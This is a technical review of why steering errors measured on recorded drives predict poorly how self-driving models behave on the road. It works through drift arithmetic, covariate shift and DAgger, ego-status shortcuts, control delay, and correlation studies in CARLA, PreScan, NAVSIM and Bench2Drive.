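At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, an error of 5 degrees at the steering wheel is 0.33 degrees, or 0.0058 radians, at the road wheels. The car then drifts about 0.42t² metres in t seconds, so it is one metre off after about 1.6 seconds. A camera taking ten frames a second has recorded about 15 frames by then. None of them is outside a 5-degree margin, so the margin count is zero, even though a safety driver has probably taken over. Tyre slip, which the formula ignores, would slow the drift somewhat at this speed.

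Since vt is the distance travelled, s, the drift equals δs²/(2L), so over a given distance it doesn't depend on speed. The car is one metre off after 31 metres, whether that takes 1.6 seconds at 72 km/h or 3.1 seconds at 36 km/h. A higher speed gives the model and the safety driver less time to react.

The error could also alternate, 5 degrees to the left for half a second and then 5 degrees to the right for the next half-second. The MAE and the margin count would be the same as before, but the car would only weave across a band about 5 cm wide, provided its heading swings equally to either side of the road's direction. If the car starts pointing straight ahead and steers left for the first half-second, the next half-second only straightens it, so each cycle leaves it 21 cm further left. After five seconds it is about a metre too far left, even though its errors average zero.

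*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated scenario in which the model's steering error stayed below 1 degree in every frame of the offline test, but the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the lane centre when the model steered. The paper's angles appear to be road-wheel angles. At 30 km/h, a steady error of half a degree at the road wheels would move a car 1.5 m off centre in under four seconds.

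The offline threshold that Ul Haq and colleagues used also looks doubtful under the drift formula. They accepted an average error below 2.5 degrees because they calculated that an error of that size would take a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is right for a car driving in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, but if the road wheels are 2.5 degrees off, the car keeps turning and ends up about 4 metres off centre. Keeping the drift to one metre would require an error of no more than about 0.6 degrees, so their threshold was roughly four times too lenient. They report that halving it does not change their conclusions, but 1.25 degrees is still about twice what the formula allows.

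If persistence were the main cause of the gap, a formula that adds up signed errors over several frames should predict driving better than one that treats each frame separately. Codevilla and colleagues tried this and were surprised to find no improvement, possibly because a model can correct its own drift, which a recording can't show. Suppose a model steers 5 degrees too far left but also steers 10 degrees back to the right for every metre it is left of centre. The recording shows only the 5-degree bias, but on the road, if the model corrects smoothly, the car settles half a metre left of centre and stays there.

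### Covariate shift

The drift formula assumes a constant error, but a model's error can grow as the car moves to places where the human never drove. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the driving time.

Divide a drive into T steps. At each step an expert takes one action, and on the expert's own route the model chooses a different action with probability ε. On a recording, we would expect Tε mistakes. Now let the model drive, and assume the worst, that it is lost for good after its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the reasoning. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>t−1</sup>, and the model is then wrong for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all t gives approximately

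εT² / 2

as long as Tε is small. The table assumes ten frames a second and one mistake per 10,000 frames.

| Length of drive | Expected wrong frames on the recording | Expected wrong frames when the model drives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.06 | 18 |
| 2 minutes | 0.12 | 69 |
| 4 minutes | 0.24 | 266 |

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the figure for the recording but roughly quadruples the figure for the moving car.

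Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as a bound:

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost of a drive, and the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. The tester can define the cost in any way within this range, for example as 1 whenever the car is outside its lane. The total cost does grow quadratically on some tasks, but the bound is a worst case, and on most roads the cost grows more slowly because a car that is 10 cm off course can steer back.

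The bound also requires ε to count every difference from the expert, however small. A margin count leaves out small differences, which alone can put a car out of its lane, as in the previous example. If testers count every difference, ε will be close to 1 for a steering model, because its angle almost never equals the human's exactly, and the bound is then too loose to be useful. The argument shows how errors can compound, but it can't convert a margin count into a takeover rate.

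A model that can recover does much better. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If ε is the model's error rate in the situations it gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert can return to normal driving within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the driving time.

To make few errors in those situations, a model needs training examples from them. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The model drives, an expert supplies the correct steering for each image the model encounters, and the software adds these examples to the training set and retrains the model. The cycle then repeats.

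Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. A simple linear controller set the steering five times a second from a very coarse image. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of steering back after drifting off course. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each using one lap.

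Using DAgger with a real car would mean letting a poor model make mistakes on the road while a person supplies the correct steering. Developers therefore often create recovery examples in other ways, as NVIDIA did with its shifted images. Codevilla and colleagues had software disturb a simulated expert's steering in a tenth of their training data, so that the recordings showed the expert recovering. They also added cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right.

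| Training data | Trials completed in the training town (of 25) | Trials completed in a new town and new weather (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, no disturbances | 21 | 1 |
| One camera, disturbances | 20 | 5 |
| Three cameras, no disturbances | 21 | 2 |
| Three cameras, disturbances | 19 | 1 |

The recovery data made little difference. With 25 trials per model, even the increase from one success to five could be due to chance. These models may have failed in the new town mainly because it looked unfamiliar, and examples of recovery in the old town would not fix that.

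Later theoretical work has qualified the quadratic bound from both sides. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case DAgger does no better than plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), on the other hand, shows that plain imitation need not get worse with the length of the drive. It uses a loss that penalises the model for giving a low probability to the expert's action. With n recorded drives and a choice among |Π| candidate models, the model's drives differ from the expert's by a distance D for which

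D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π| / p) / n

where p is the probability that the bound fails. The length of the drive does not appear. But the bound can only hold if one of the candidates matches the expert, since otherwise more data could not shrink the distance to zero. No steering network matches a human that closely, so covariate shift remains a practical problem even though quadratic growth is not inevitable.

### Rare mistakes

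A ten-minute recording at ten frames a second contains 6,000 frames. Suppose model C is 1 degree off throughout, except at one junction, where it steers 90 degrees the wrong way for a second. Model D is 1.2 degrees off throughout. The MAE is 1.15 degrees for C and 1.2 for D, so C looks slightly better, although a safety driver would have to stop it at the junction.

With a 5-degree margin, C misses on 0.17 per cent of frames and D on none, but the count does not show how large the misses are. The difference is clearest here in the MSE, which is 14.5 for C and 1.4 for D. Codevilla and colleagues found a short, large steering error in a turn when they examined the model that crashed in every trial despite an ordinary average error. Elsewhere, its predictions looked no worse than those of the model that drove well.

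Averages can also hide improvements. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, to train a path planner to also recognise the road layout. In turns, the share of its planned paths that hit another road user fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. Over the whole test set, that share rose from 0.59 to 0.89 per cent, because turns make up only 13 per cent of the scenes and the planner got worse on straight roads. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected a change that helped in turns.

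Some situations are so rare that the recording doesn't contain them. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, describe real driving data as almost entirely uneventful, with very few near-collisions or pedestrians stepping out suddenly. To give difficult moments more influence, they weight each error by the model's uncertainty. They measure this by running the network several times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and checking how much its output varies. The weighting helps only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. If a model confidently followed a tar seam as if it were a lane marking, that dangerous error would get a low weight.

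### Shortcuts from the car's own motion

On a recorded drive, a model that only repeats the human's steering angle from the previous frame would stay within a 5-degree margin on almost every frame. At ten frames a second, a driver who turns the wheel at 30 degrees a second changes the angle by only 3 degrees between frames. In a moving car, the model would keep repeating its own last angle, so if it started on a straight road, it would drive straight on at the first bend.

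A network can learn something similar to such a model without anyone intending it, if its inputs include the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn, known as the ego status. Li and colleagues built a small network, Ego-MLP, that received the ego status and a navigation command but no camera images. They compared it with two planners, UniAD and VAD, which use cameras as well as the ego status. Each planned the next three seconds of driving.

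| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, without cameras | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

The network without cameras came closest to the human's path. When Li and colleagues removed the ego status (the car's own motion data, such as speed) from UniAD and VAD, their average distances from that path rose to 1.03 m and 1.25 m, worse than driving straight ahead. In another test, giving VAD blank images raised its average distance only from 0.37 to 0.46 m, while halving the speed reading with the images intact raised it to 3.19 m.

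In nuScenes, 73.9 per cent of the data is straight driving, where continuing the current motion is usually right. The recorded motion also comes from a human who was driving well. Once the model drives, its ego status (the car's current motion) reflects the model's own mistakes. If the car has begun to turn left in error, that input is a cue to turn further left.

The camera-free network looks less impressive when we count paths that cross the road edge, but this measure is also flawed, because a planner can score well by barely moving. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed reading to zero, the planner predicted almost no movement, and the share of paths crossing the edge fell to 1.23 per cent.

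All these tests used recordings, so they don't show how the planners would drive. *LaWanle* (2026) cites simulated emergencies, modelled on Euro NCAP crash tests, in which the car encountered a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. UniAD collided in 89 per cent of the runs and VAD in 93 per cent. Extrapolating the car's motion would cause such collisions, but so would other weaknesses. These emergencies are also much harder than everyday driving.

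The risk is lower for a steering model like DAVE-2, which receives one image at a time and cannot infer how the car is moving. Networks that receive a series of images may be able to infer the motion. Chauffeur, a model from the Udacity competition, bases each steering angle on the previous 100 images.

Offline error can still be useful for comparing similar models. Wang and colleagues report a finding by a team at Waymo that, within one family of network designs, offline error and failures in closed-loop tests both fall predictably as data and computing power increase. The relationship does not hold across different designs. This may be because models of one design rely on the same shortcuts to a similar degree, so the shortcuts affect their scores about equally.

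A model can still rely on shortcuts in a closed-loop test, where it steers the car. Many simulators give a model the next point on its route, and research cited by *Comfortably Stuck* shows that models learn to steer towards this point instead of using the road. Similarly, PilotNet's reliance on image distortions raised its score in NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator.

### Delay, slow steering and speed

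In a test on recordings, the software can take a minute to process each frame without affecting the score. In a car, the camera, the network and the steering motor each add a delay, during which the car keeps moving. If the total delay is 0.2 seconds, a car at 36 km/h travels two metres before it responds to a camera image.

Take a model that predicts the human's angle perfectly. With the delay, the car drives the same curve as the human but begins it two metres late. If nothing corrects this, the distance between the two paths after the bend is

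y = vτ sin θ

where τ is the delay and θ the angle through which the road turns. After a 30-degree bend the car is one metre too far towards the outside, and at 72 km/h it would be two metres. The offline error is zero in both cases.

Delay also makes corrections less reliable. A car steering back to the centre will still be turning when it gets there, because its last command was based on an older image. It overshoots and has to correct the other way. At higher speeds the car travels further during the delay and responds more strongly to the same steering angle, so a model that is steady in town may weave on a motorway.

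Engineers can compensate by training the model to predict the steering angle the car will need 0.2 seconds later. A tester who compares this prediction with the human driver's current angle will count errors that aren't there, just as when the camera and steering records are out of sync. The model would make more errors on the recording, even though humans would probably intervene less often on the road.

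Error counts on recorded drives ignore how fast the steering motor can turn the wheel. If its limit is 60 degrees a second, a command that jumps from 0 to 30 degrees takes half a second to carry out, even though it is scored as correct immediately. A slow motor can also help by smoothing out commands that jitter from frame to frame, so a model with many small misses in alternating directions may drive better than its score suggests.

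For models that plan a path, the controller that turns the path into steering can also make recorded-drive errors differ from interventions. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that average displacement error treats each point of the path separately, so it misses sudden changes of speed between points and plans that don't connect with how the car is already moving. Its method repairs the planned path without retraining the model. The repair keeps the path's end point, so the final displacement error doesn't change. The method won a closed-loop competition in the simulator HUGSIM. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) adds that plans that change from one frame to the next can destabilize the controller, even if each plan is close to the human's path.

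A recording also fixes the car's speed. The Estonian group drove its test car at 80 per cent of the human's speed, so a car drifting off course took a quarter longer to cover the same 31 metres. The model therefore received more images from which to correct the drift, and the driver could wait longer before taking over. At the human's speed, the same model would probably have needed more takeovers, but its offline score would have been the same.

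### Large errors without a takeover

A steering error matters less if it is short. Suppose glare makes a model steer 15 degrees the wrong way for three frames at 36 km/h. If the recorded-drive test allows a 5-degree margin, all three frames count as errors. On the road, the error lasts 0.3 seconds and leaves the car pointing about one degree off course, so it drifts 19 cm sideways in the next second. A model that responds normally to the following images will correct this before the safety driver has a reason to act.

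Some errors arise because the human driver's steering wanders. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute steering of less than about 3 degrees in the Udacity recordings to a human driver's natural fluctuation, which occurs even on a straight road. A model that holds the wheel still doesn't copy these movements, so each one produces an error.

Several actions may also be safe in the same situation. If a model changes lane on an empty motorway two seconds later than the human did, its steering will be counted as wrong on most frames of both manoeuvres. Guan and colleagues list this among the structural reasons why error counts and interventions disagree, and consider it most serious in traffic, where drivers can often choose between going first and giving way.

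Some evidence suggests that large, sustained errors are rarely harmless. Ul Haq and colleagues ran three steering models through 90 simulated scenarios each. In 76 of the 270 runs the average offline error was at least 2.5 degrees, and in 74 of these the car also strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre. The two exceptions were only just over the error threshold, and the researchers think the car would have strayed further on a longer road. But if these are road-wheel angles, an average error of 2.5 degrees over a whole scenario corresponds to almost 40 degrees at the steering wheel. The result is weak evidence about how a model that occasionally misses a 5-degree margin at the steering wheel would drive.

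### Takeovers without a steering error

A safety driver may take over while the model is steering exactly as a human would, for example because the car is going too fast. Suppose the human driver slowed to 36 km/h for a bend with a radius of 50 metres, where the sideways acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. If the test car's speed control holds 54 km/h, the sideways acceleration rises to 4.5 metres per second squared, and many safety drivers would intervene. The bend needs nearly the same steering angle at both speeds, so the intervention would not correspond to a steering error.

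Traffic also makes the two measures differ. A model that only follows its lane may do so perfectly while heading towards a parked van or an oncoming lorry on a narrow road. Other road users in a recording do not react to the model, and Guan and colleagues note that offline scores typically don't register broken traffic rules. A cautious driver will also take over in places where the car was never in danger.

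After such a drive, testers can't look up the steering error at each takeover, because there is no human steering angle to compare with the model's. They can have a person drive the same stretch and run the model on that recording. If the model's angles match the person's, the takeover probably had another cause, although a match does not rule out drift or delay.

The table lists a test for each cause. In its second column, "too good" means the recording makes the model look better than its takeover rate does, and "too bad" means it makes the model look worse.

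| Cause | Offline score compared with takeovers | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Small error that persists | Too good | Average the signed error over one or two seconds, then let the model steer the same stretch in a simulator |
| Covariate shift | Too good | Start the car off-centre and at an angle, and check whether the model brings it back |
| Rare large error | Too good | Score every bend and junction separately and report the worst |
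| Situation missing from the recording | Too good | Stage the situation in a simulator or on a closed track |
| Shortcut from the car's own motion | Too good | Blank the images, then change the speed reading, and see which affects the output more |
| Delay or slow steering motor | Usually too good; too bad if the model steers ahead to compensate | Measure the delay in the car and repeat the simulation with and without it |
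| Lower speed in the road test than on the recording | Too bad | Repeat the route at several speeds on a closed track |
| Several safe angles | Too bad | Check whether the model's own path stays in the lane and clear of obstacles |
| Short error that the model corrects | Too bad | Insert the error in a simulator and measure how far the car strays |
| Traffic or unsuitable speed | Too good | Record a cause for each takeover and count steering failures separately |
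| Cautious safety driver | Too good | Have several drivers test the same model, and simulate what would have happened without each takeover |

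## What comparisons in simulation found

In a simulator, researchers can test dozens of models on recordings, let the same models drive, and check whether those with smaller steering errors drive better. Codevilla and colleagues did this with 45 steering models in CARLA, a simulator of towns with moving traffic and pedestrians. The most common error measure correlated weakly with driving quality, and some others correlated more strongly. The correlation was strongest when the recordings included views from side cameras.

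### Forty-five models in a virtual town

The models differed in their training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving), the depth of their networks, their loss functions and several other settings. The team tested each model at 11 stages of training. Each driving test consisted of 25 trips to a set destination, and the success rate is the share of trips the model completed. The models only steered. The software expert that had driven in the training recordings controlled the accelerator and brake, so the results don't show how well a model would control its speed.

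The main results come from Town 2 in soft rain at sunset, a town and weather that were not in the training data. The team excluded the half of the models with the worst offline scores to focus on the better ones. The table shows how strongly each offline measure correlated with the success rate among the remaining models. It omits the minus signs, which arise because larger errors go with fewer completed trips.

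| Offline measure | Images in the offline test | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, expert's steering disturbed | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Thresholded relative error | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Quantized classification error | Front camera | 0.65 |

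A correlation of 0.39 means squared error accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in success rate. The measures in the last two rows are the closest to a margin count. One uses a margin proportional to the expert's steering angle, and the other compares only left, straight and right. Both correlated with success rate much more strongly than squared error did, but only slightly more strongly than absolute error. The study did not include a simple count of errors larger than a fixed margin, such as 5 degrees.

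Changing the images helped more than changing the formula. The side cameras show the road roughly as a car facing the wrong way would see it, so the correct response is to steer back. With these images, the offline test measures whether a model can recover, which it must do on the road because of covariate shift. Disturbing the expert's steering has a similar but smaller effect. The side-camera images were very useful for testing, although training on them made little difference, as the previous section described.

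These correlations are not precise to two decimal places. The worst half of the models differs from measure to measure, so the rows describe partly different sets of models, and several points in each comparison are the same model at different stages of training. Chance also affects the success rates, because 25 trips is a small sample. If the true rates in Town 2 were spread evenly between 0 and 60 per cent, even a perfect offline score would correlate with the measured rates at only about 0.90. Most of the gap between 0.39 and 1 would still have other causes.

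Measures of driving also correlate imperfectly with each other. Codevilla and colleagues recorded the distance driven between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement, which is the measure in their study closest to distance per intervention. It correlated at 0.77 with the success rate but at only 0.44 with the average share of the route that a model covered. Even an offline score that predicted the success rate perfectly would therefore be an imperfect guide to how often the car did something dangerous.

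### Equal errors, different drivers

A correlation describes a trend across many models, but a developer often has to choose between two. For some pairs of models in the detailed results of Codevilla and colleagues, the offline score would not have helped with that choice.

| Model | Town | Mean squared error | Frames beyond a tenth of the expert's angle | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one camera, no disturbances | 2 | 0.0066 | 94.7% | 4% |
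| Trained on balanced frames | 2 | 0.0066 | 93.0% | 56% |
| Trained on absolute error | 1 | 0.0012 | 89.1% | 96% |
| Trained on 12 minutes of driving | 1 | 0.0086 | 97.0% | 44% |

The first two models have the same squared error, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14. Chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in 10,000 comparisons. The relative margin count ranks the better driver first, but by less than two percentage points.

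The third row shows that the relative margin count can rank these models, but its value alone does not indicate how well any of them drives, so it could not be used as a pass mark. By this count the model was wrong on 89 per cent of frames, yet it completed 24 of its 25 trips in the town where it had trained. A model that completed fewer than half of its trips in the same town was wrong on 97 per cent.

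Codevilla and colleagues also imitated the choices a developer makes by arranging models in six groups and varying one setting within each. In both towns, they checked whether the model with the best offline score in each group completed the most trips. It did in 10 of the 12 cases when scored by the relative margin count, and in 6 when scored by squared error. Picking at random would have been right about five times, if we count ties as correct. In five of the six cases where squared error failed, the model with the lowest error was the worst driver in its group or tied for worst. Some of these differences are tiny. In one of the two cases where the relative margin count failed, the difference was a single trip.

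The team looked most closely at the two models mentioned earlier, which had similar prediction errors although one crashed in every trial. The crashing model was trained on squared error with only a front camera, and the other on absolute error with three cameras. The recorded crashes happened in Town 1, so an unfamiliar town can't explain them. The crashing model drove straight without trouble for a while, then turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

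*Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of virtual and physical testing, compares tests on recordings to the unit tests that programmers run on single components. It says that tests on recordings can reveal badly trained networks but are ineffective for a self-driving car in use, because nobody can trace how a small prediction error will lead to a failure. The results from CARLA fit both claims fairly well. The model with 12 minutes of training had by far the largest squared error in Town 2 and completed no trips there. But the model that completed only 4 per cent of its trips had one of the smaller errors, so a test on recordings would not have caught it.

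### Which situations a model fails in

If offline errors could also show where a particular model will fail, testers could reserve driving tests, which are slow, for the situations that need them. Ul Haq and colleagues tested this idea with three models from the Udacity competition, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, extending their earlier study of the first two. They used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, in which one scenario could take up to 20 or 30 minutes to run.

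The researchers described each scenario by 32 features, including the shape of the road, the weather and whether there were buildings. For the main comparison they generated 90 scenarios, enough to cover every pair of feature values, and ran all three models through each one. In the offline test, the simulator moved the car along the road and supplied both the images and the steering angles the road required. There was no human driver, so natural wandering at the wheel could not create errors. In the online test, the model steered the car.

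A model passed a scenario offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre.

| Model | Passed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed both | Failed offline, passed online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 36 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 23 | 1 |
| All three | 44 | 150 | 74 | 2 |

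The two tests disagreed in 46 per cent of Autumn's scenarios, 63 per cent of Chauffeur's and 60 per cent of Komanda's. In nearly all of these scenarios, the model passed the test on the recording but failed when it drove in simulation. Most lane departures therefore happened without a large average steering error.

An offline pass was a poor predictor of an online pass. The models failed 83 per cent of all the online driving tests, and they still failed 77 per cent of those for which they had passed offline. An offline failure was more informative, since 97 per cent of those runs also failed online. That is more than chance would explain, but with so many runs failing overall, even a mediocre predictor of failure would look reliable.

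The models probably failed so often because the scenarios included snow, rain and fog, whereas Udacity's real test video shows only sunny weather. Their high failure rate means we can't use the study to estimate how often a pass would be wrong for a model that usually keeps its lane.

The ranking of the three models also depended on the recording. On Udacity's real video, Autumn had the smallest average error, followed by Komanda and then Chauffeur. In the offline test on simulated scenarios, the order was reversed, with Chauffeur failing least often and Autumn most often. When the models drove, each failed 72 to 76 scenarios, so there was little difference between them for the offline tests to predict.

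Ul Haq and colleagues had first checked that simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. They matched 92 simulated drives to similar stretches of the real video and compared each model's average error on the two. The errors were within 2.5 degrees of each other in about 96 per cent of the pairs for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66 per cent for Chauffeur. This tolerance is generous because it is as large as the biggest error a model may have and still pass. A model could therefore pass on one set of images and fail on the other, even though the two sets counted as "consistent".

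The team then looked for conditions under which the offline test could replace the online one. They used software to find the features most closely linked to agreement between the tests, turned these into simple rules, and generated more scenarios to check each rule. This brought the total to more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

| Model | Condition | What the rule predicts | How often it was right |
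|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Curved road | Tests disagree | 95% |
| Chauffeur | Straight road beside a pavement | Tests agree | 71% |
| Chauffeur | Curved road | Tests agree | 55% |
| Komanda | Rain and no buildings | Tests agree | 59% |

No rule predicted agreement between the two tests with a probability above 71 per cent, give or take 10 points. Even under the conditions where agreement was most likely, a tester who skipped the driving test would be misled about three times in ten. The rules for one model also did not hold for the other. On curved roads the tests nearly always disagreed about Autumn, while for Chauffeur they agreed slightly more often than not. Ul Haq and colleagues explain that Chauffeur predicts so poorly on curves that it fails both tests there.

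### Longer routes

Aich and colleagues returned to the comparison between models, also in CARLA but with harder driving. Their benchmark has 36 routes with an average length of 1.5 km in several towns. Their models output a path that sets both the steering and the speed. As their main result they used CARLA's driving score:

DS = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ Pᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the share of route i that the car completed, and Pᵢ is a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Unlike with a success rate, a car that covers 95 per cent of a route gets some credit, but it loses points for running a red light on the way.

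Researchers compared 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that combines a camera image with laser-scanner data. They made the variants by swapping the part of the network that processes images, removing the laser scanner from some versions, and saving versions at several stages of training. They also created weaker drivers by switching off 10 to 30 per cent of the network at random while it drove.

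The measures that had done best in the older study did worse in this one. Thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with driving score, compared with 0.64 with success rate in the earlier tests. For quantized classification error, the figures were 0.22 and 0.65. The best of the established measures reached about 0.61.

Aich and colleagues attribute the drop to the simplicity of the earlier tests, which they say ignored collisions and infractions. That is too harsh, because Codevilla and colleagues included other vehicles and pedestrians and measured the distance between infractions, though they did not correlate it with offline error. The difference in what the models controlled seems a better explanation. Braking too late lowers a model's driving score, but no steering measure can detect it.

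The threshold may also partly explain the correlation of 0.22. Aich and colleagues counted steering as "straight" up to a value of 0.5, which they call the midpoint of their steering range. In CARLA, a value of 1 is full lock. In an ordinary bend, both the expert and a model that missed the bend would therefore count as going straight, and no error would be recorded. A lower threshold might have given a higher correlation.

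### An error weighted by uncertainty

As described in the previous section, Aich and colleagues weight each error by the model's uncertainty. If uᵢ is the variance of the model's outputs over repeated runs on image i with random parts of the network switched off, the uncertainty-weighted error (UWE) is

UWE = Σₜ βₜ × (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ<sup>γ</sup> ℓₜ(aᵢ, âᵢ)

where ℓₜ is an ordinary error such as the absolute or squared error, βₜ sets how much each kind of error contributes, and γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. Suppose a model is 2 degrees off on two images, with a variance of 0.01 on the first and 0.09 on the second. With γ at 0.5, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, so the second error counts three times as much as the first.

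This measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, the highest in the study. But Aich and colleagues call the weights βₜ "optimized" and do not describe testing them on a separate group of models. If they chose the weights to suit the same 82 variants, 0.69 is too high. The fitting alone should not add much, because adjusting two numbers to 82 independent results would raise a correlation of this size by only about 0.01.

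The larger problem is that the 82 results are not independent, since many come from the same network at different stages of training. Even if they were independent, the 95 per cent interval around 0.69 would be about 0.56 to 0.79, which includes the best older measure's 0.61. Comparing the measures on the same models is somewhat more precise than that interval implies, but the improvement still needs to be confirmed on designs that were not used in the fitting.

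The team switched off parts of the network both to create poor drivers and to measure uncertainty, so high uncertainty might simply show which variants they had damaged. One of their checks is evidence against this. When they applied the uncertainty weights from a single model to all the variants, the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that model had trained. These shared weights could not have reflected the damage to each variant, and they probably work by picking out difficult images.

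When the team estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80. This costs more computing, particularly for large models.

### Small vehicles

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with small robotic cars, using camera-only models. In one set of trials, on a level floor under constant light, the car had to deal with traffic lights and with mechanical toys, including robots and dinosaurs, that crossed its path. In these trials, the uncertainty-weighted error for steering and throttle together correlated with all five measures of driving better than the other offline measures did.

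The other trials used a large radio-controlled car, fitted with a camera and a small computer, that drove across a pedestrian plaza. The models had been trained on 32,356 images of pavements at different times of day and in different weather. The test route had five turns, an uneven surface and three pedestrians crossing. An emergency stop was available in case something went wrong.

On the plaza, the weighted error was the best predictor of the success rate, but the plain absolute error for steering and throttle predicted the driving score better. The researchers suggest that conditions on the plaza differed more between the recordings and the live runs. In both settings, the two threshold measures did worse than the weighted error.

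These trials are useful because the cars had real cameras, motors and wheels, which a simulator only approximates. But the routes were short and the cars were much lighter than road cars. Aich and colleagues present the trials as a preliminary step and leave tests with full-sized cars to later work.

### Simulated scores for planned paths

For models that output a path, researchers have tried to keep the convenience of recordings while replacing the distance from the human's path with something closer to driving quality. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the best-known attempt. The model receives recorded sensor data and plans four seconds of driving. Software then simulates a car following that plan, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, and calculates the PDM score:

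PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car always keeps enough time before a possible collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

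A plan that makes 80 per cent of the possible progress and has no other faults scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the same plan leaves the road, it scores 0. A plan that passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the human driver can get full marks, which it could not if it were scored by a steering margin or displacement error.

*NAVSIM* also dealt with the large share of uneventful driving in recordings. On the unfiltered data, a planner that kept going straight at constant speed scored 79 per cent, not far below the human drivers' 91. After filtering removed the scenes that were too easy or had faulty labels, the same planner scored 22 per cent and the humans 95.

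They then compared offline and closed-loop scores for a range of planners in 396 scenes of nuPlan, another driving simulator. The PDM score matched the closed-loop results better than a score based on distance from the human's path did. But the planners received maps and the exact positions of other road users, so the test doesn't show how the score works for models that use cameras. The PDM score is also a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two scores use largely the same formula and should agree more easily than two independent measures would.

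The first version cannot show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes, because the model plans only once. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a second stage. The software works out where the first plan would have taken the car and gives the model reconstructed images that depend on that result, and the model plans again. Like the side cameras in the study by Codevilla and colleagues, this stage puts the model in places that the human driver never reached. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore places the method closer to closed-loop testing than the first version is.

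The new score also penalises driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights, and it rewards keeping to the lane. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a filter that removes the model's penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene, for example by crossing a line to pass a parked van.

In the pseudo-simulation study, scores from two four-second plans correlated strongly with scores from eight seconds of closed-loop driving in nuPlan, especially for planners that learn from data. Eight seconds is long enough to show that a planner recovers poorly, but a small drift may take longer to carry a car out of its lane.

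### From NAVSIM to Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues looked for a link between planners' scores on two benchmarks. They collected published results for 15 planners and found eight with both a PDM score from NAVSIM and a driving score from Bench2Drive, which tests models in CARLA on 220 short routes with traffic that reacts. A car that completes a Bench2Drive route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42.

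| Planner | PDM score | Driving score in Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, though this is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. It is much higher than the correlation for distance from the human's path, which Wang and colleagues report as −0.36 across seven planners, although the figures in their table give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither of these two values is distinguishable from zero.

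Much of the agreement comes from the weaker planners. Leaving out the three with the lowest PDM scores reduces the rank correlation to 0.6 among the other five. Wang and colleagues note that a planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and some adjacent planners in the table differ by less than that.

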